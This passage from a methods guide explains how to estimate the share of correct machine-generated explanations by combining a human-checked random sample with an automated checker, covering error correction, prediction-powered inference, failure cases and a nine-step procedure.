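If the checker accepted 160 of the 200, the judges must have found 145 correct, which is also 72.5%. Using the checker shrinks the margin of error from 6.2 points to 5.2, about as much as having the judges read 80 more explanations would. The checker also helps correct for an unusual sample. If it had accepted 84% of the sample but only 80% of the full set, the sample would probably have been a little too easy, and the formula would lower the judges' figure by 4 points.

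A bad checker can make the estimate less precise. If it disagreed with the judges on 60 of the 200 hand-checked explanations, the margin of error would be wider than with the hand-check alone. Researchers should calculate both margins before deciding which estimate to report.

### When the correction fails

The sensitivity and specificity measured on one dataset may be wrong for another. If specificity is 0.60 on captions but 0.40 on longer texts, and the checker accepts 80% of the explanations in each, then 73% of the explanations are correct on captions but only 57% on the longer texts. Using the caption figures for both would make the two datasets look equally well explained. Prover-based systems do show such differences between datasets. Explanation-Refiner missed far more valid explanations on WorldTree than on e-SNLI, and MATP had trouble mainly with FOLIO.

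The same problem affects comparisons between models. A checker that favours long explanations, or explanations from its own model family, has a different specificity for each model, so its bias can look like a difference in explanation quality.

The formula also becomes unreliable when sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1, because it then divides by almost zero. At that point the checker is no better than a random guess. A negative result, or one above 100%, suggests that the error rates came from different material or from too small a sample.

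Prediction-powered inference avoids some of these problems because it measures the checker's errors on the set being studied, but it requires judges to read a random sample of the explanations. If they read only the ones the checker rejected, they will never find the ones it wrongly accepted. Neither method can correct the judges' own mistakes, and when careful judges disagree about an explanation, the "true rate" depends on whose verdict is used.

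### How to divide the work

For a set of several thousand explanations, a reasonable procedure is:

1. Write the criteria first and give the same ones to the judges and the checker. A prover that tests validity can't stand in for judges who are scoring truth.
2. Draw about 200 random explanations from each dataset and each model. Have judges score them before they see the checker's verdicts, so that they don't just agree with it.
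3. Run the checker on everything, including the sample. Count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately for each dataset and model.
4. If the checker uses a threshold, choose it on a separate set of hand-checked explanations. Choosing it on the same 200 would make the checker look better than it is.
5. Estimate the true rate with prediction-powered inference, and report the plain hand-count next to it. Where the checker does too badly to help, use the hand-count alone.
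6. Treat explanations that the checker can't process as a separate group. Have judges read a random sample of them, and weight the result by the size of the group.
7. Use any remaining time to read the explanations that the checker finds most suspicious. This finds faults quickly, but keep these verdicts out of the estimate, because the explanations aren't a random sample.
8. If a model rewrites explanations until they pass, have judges read a new sample of the final versions, with the formulas beside them if the checker is a prover.
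9. Draw a new sample whenever the dataset, the model, the prompt or the checker changes.
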